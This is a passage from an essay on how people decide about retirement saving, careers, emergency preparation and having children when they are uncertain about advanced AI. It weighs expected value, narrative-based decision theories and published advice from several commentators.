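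The answer is a "reference narrative", a story of how a person realistically expects things to go. Risk, on this view, is whatever could make that story fail. The woman's reference narrative might be that she works until her late sixties and then lives modestly on her pension. She would ask what could ruin this plan and look for a plan that survives many surprises, for example by keeping some of her savings where she could reach them if she lost her job. Her original table didn't include that option, and she can find it this way without estimating any probabilities.

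One of their examples is the bin Laden raid. Obama's advisers gave him widely different probabilities, and he later complained that such figures disguised the uncertainty instead of giving him useful information. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner discuss the same raid in *Superforecasting* (2015), but they think that differing estimates are evidence, and that a leader can combine them into a better estimate than "fifty-fifty".

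The forecasting tournament that Friedman and colleagues analysed supports Tetlock and Gardner on short-term political events, but it is much weaker evidence about a pension due in 30 years. Kay and King also need some idea of likelihood, because no plan can survive every possible event. The woman doesn't prepare for smallpox returning and her currency collapsing in the same week, probably because she thinks that too improbable. Kay and King's advice is more useful for finding options and possible failures than for deciding how much of her income to spend guarding against each failure.

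Samuel Johnson, Avri Bilovich and David Tuckett set out conviction narrative theory in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2023 to explain how people decide when they can't assign probabilities to outcomes. According to the theory, people first adopt a story that feels right as an explanation of what they see, then use it to imagine the future, and choose according to how that future makes them feel. Stories also spread from person to person, so a decision depends partly on the people someone spends time with.

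The woman might read that researchers are resigning and conclude that the companies have lost control. She then pictures 2040, feels dread, and stops saving because planning for 2058 seems pointless. Her brother compares AI with electricity, which transformed work slowly. He pictures himself at 70 with a small flat and a good pension, and keeps saving. Neither has estimated a probability. In fuzzy-trace theory, people also decide without exact numbers, but they rely on a simple gist instead of a causal story.

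Part of the evidence for the theory comes from Tuckett's interviews with fund managers, who must buy and sell shares without knowing what they will be worth. A story gave them enough conviction to act. But a convincing story can be wrong, and Tuckett also describes investors who became so attached to an exciting story that they pushed contrary facts out of mind. Johnson has also found in experiments that people who think an explanation is probably right often make predictions as if it were certainly right. The woman and her brother would both make that mistake if they planned for a single future.

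A defender of expected value could accept the theory as a description of how people decide and still deny that it is good advice. Deciding which story "feels right" looks a lot like judging which is most probable, but without making the probabilities add up to 100%. A supporter of the theory could reply that a person with no story wouldn't know which outcomes to assign probabilities to. So the woman might use stories to build her table, and then ask how likely an early death would have to be before she changed her plan.

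### Advice about saving

Most published advice is closer to the woman's table than to any one theory. Mowshowitz thinks extinction is very likely if anyone builds AGI soon, but the central claim of his 2023 essay is that "Normal Life is Worth Living" even at a high P(doom). He reasons that a normal future could still happen, and that people who haven't prepared for it will worry as it approaches. He says living as if there were no tomorrow may be fun for a week or a month but feels empty after that. He advises people to save most of what they would otherwise save and to avoid large debts apart from a mortgage.

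This argument is mainly about values rather than probability. If spending the pension early brings little joy, the woman gains less from it even if she dies young. If saving half were worth only 31 in that future instead of 35, the threshold for cutting her savings in half would rise from 67% to 91%. A person could therefore agree with Soares about the danger and with Mowshowitz about the pension.

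Mowshowitz mentions that RAND Corporation staff, who planned for nuclear war, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live to retirement. Their reasoning may not have been crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster, but those who did live to retire would still have needed the money.

The forum post *How much money should we be saving for retirement* offers a simple rule that does use a probability: people save a percentage of their usual amount equal to their estimated chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire. Someone who puts that chance at 40% saves 40% as much as usual. This gives a similar result to the calculation above, in which a 50% chance of early death cut saving from 10% of income to 5.3%. But transformative AI isn't the same as death. The rule treats savings as useless once such AI arrives, though the post acknowledges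 that they could still matter if there were no basic income or only a small one.

Elon Musk gives the most extreme advice, and he bases it on abundance rather than extinction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, quotes him as saying that money put away for 10 or 20 years from now "won't matter". If the ordinary future and abundance were the only possibilities, the woman, given her values, would need to be more than 83% sure of abundance before saving less and more than 91% sure before stopping. Pension economist Olivia Mitchell calls Musk's advice risky and potentially damaging, according to the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* (2026).

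Schrager answers Musk without giving odds. If AI turns out like railways or electricity, markets will rise, but not enough to make up for a lack of savings. If it is far more powerful and cures cancer, people will live longer and need money for more years. If it disappoints, markets will fall and governments will have less to spend. People need savings in all three cases. This kind of argument is attractive because someone who would make the same choice in every future doesn't need to know which is coming. But it works only if the list of possible futures is complete, and Schrager sets extinction aside.

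The possibility of losing work early is a reason to save more. Orman's *Compass to retirement* cites Boston College research that older workers leave an industry faster once AI enters it, and tells people over 50 not to rely on working longer. The same possibility weakens Levin's case for Italy. Levin thinks AGI is more than 80% likely before 2037. If the woman gives the ordinary future 20% and divides the rest equally between abundance and early death, saving half scores slightly higher than keeping on, at 66.8 against 66. If she instead allows 20% for lasting job loss and 30% each for abundance and death, keeping on scores higher, at 65.5 against 62.6. So Levin's advice to spend more depends on AI going either very well or very badly, with little chance of anything in between.

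Someone who doesn't pay into a pension may also be saving for other risks. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said he wasn't putting money into his retirement account but wanted to be financially ready for an armed conflict or other disaster involving AI. Many people have little choice. In a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, only 55% of American adults had enough put aside to cover three months' expenses.

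Annapurna (2026) asked a forum full of people worried about AI, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* The first two replies both favoured saving, and one said that even someone with an 80% chance of being dead in two years needs a plan for the other 20%. These are the views of a few people who chose to comment, so they are weak evidence of how worried people in general behave. Given her values, the woman would save half at an 80% chance of early death, which is a reasonable way to plan for the other 20%.

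### Careers and emergencies

The post *Career decisions if you take AGI seriously* leaves out extinction because it doesn't "change what you actually do tomorrow". That is roughly true for someone choosing between accountancy and nursing, since extinction would end both careers, but not for someone like Tsimerman, who might work on preventing it.

Qureshi (2026) interviewed Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who plans for three futures, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. Todd doesn't think everyone should plan around the earliest date. A senior official may have influence now, while a new graduate may do more good after building skills. He also wouldn't tell a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber. Office wages may fall and plumbers' wages may rise, but the pay gap is wide and could take years to close. He suggests office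 work that is harder for AI, such as managing people. But someone already torn between college and a trade has more reason than before to choose the trade.

Career advice can go out of date quickly. In 2023 Mowshowitz recommended learning to code, adding that if AI eliminated the demand for programmers, they would have bigger problems than losing their jobs. By May 2026 Todd described AI as very good at software tasks that take several hours. If a programmer lost their job while the rest of the economy carried on, the job loss would be a serious problem, and the woman's savings would matter most in that future.

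*When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* discusses emergencies almost entirely without probabilities. Preparation helps only in disasters that are bad but survivable, such as a pandemic or a cyberattack, because it is useless if everyone dies and unnecessary if life goes on as normal. The post therefore recommends cheap steps that would be useful in many different disasters, and spending no more than about a week and a few hundred pounds on them. This limit is a kind of satisficing, and it is easier to justify than a minimum score for a whole life because going slightly over or under it makes so little difference.

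### Children

The warnings of September 2026 reached many people who already had children. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, who was walking home from her children's elementary school when she read posts saying that AI could cause human extinction, and stopped abruptly a block away.

Mowshowitz is firmly in favour of having children. He thinks they make the world better even if it then ends, and says he would rather exist for a while than never exist. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* also describes having children as probably good despite the risk, but as something to think through first. Levin tells people not to rush, expecting that by the 2030s fertility medicine will make having a baby in one's forties about as routine as in one's thirties.

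Expected value is least helpful in deciding whether to have a child, because knowing the probability of extinction would leave two questions open. One is what being a parent will be worth to the person deciding. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that people can't know this until they are parents, because the experience changes what they care about. The other is how to count the child's own life, since people disagree about whether a short, happy life is better than none.

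Regret is more useful here because the possible mistakes are so different from those in the pension case. The woman can change her pension contributions next month, but if she waits for a treatment that doesn't arrive, she may lose the chance to have a child. If she hurries, she may have one with the wrong partner, which is the mistake Levin hopes to prevent. Someone who already wants a child with a partner they trust gains little and risks a lot by following Levin's advice.

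Parents must also decide what to tell their children about the danger. Mowshowitz wouldn't hide it from his own, any more than he would hide the risk of nuclear war. But he sees no use in telling them that they may not get to grow up, since it would only distress them.
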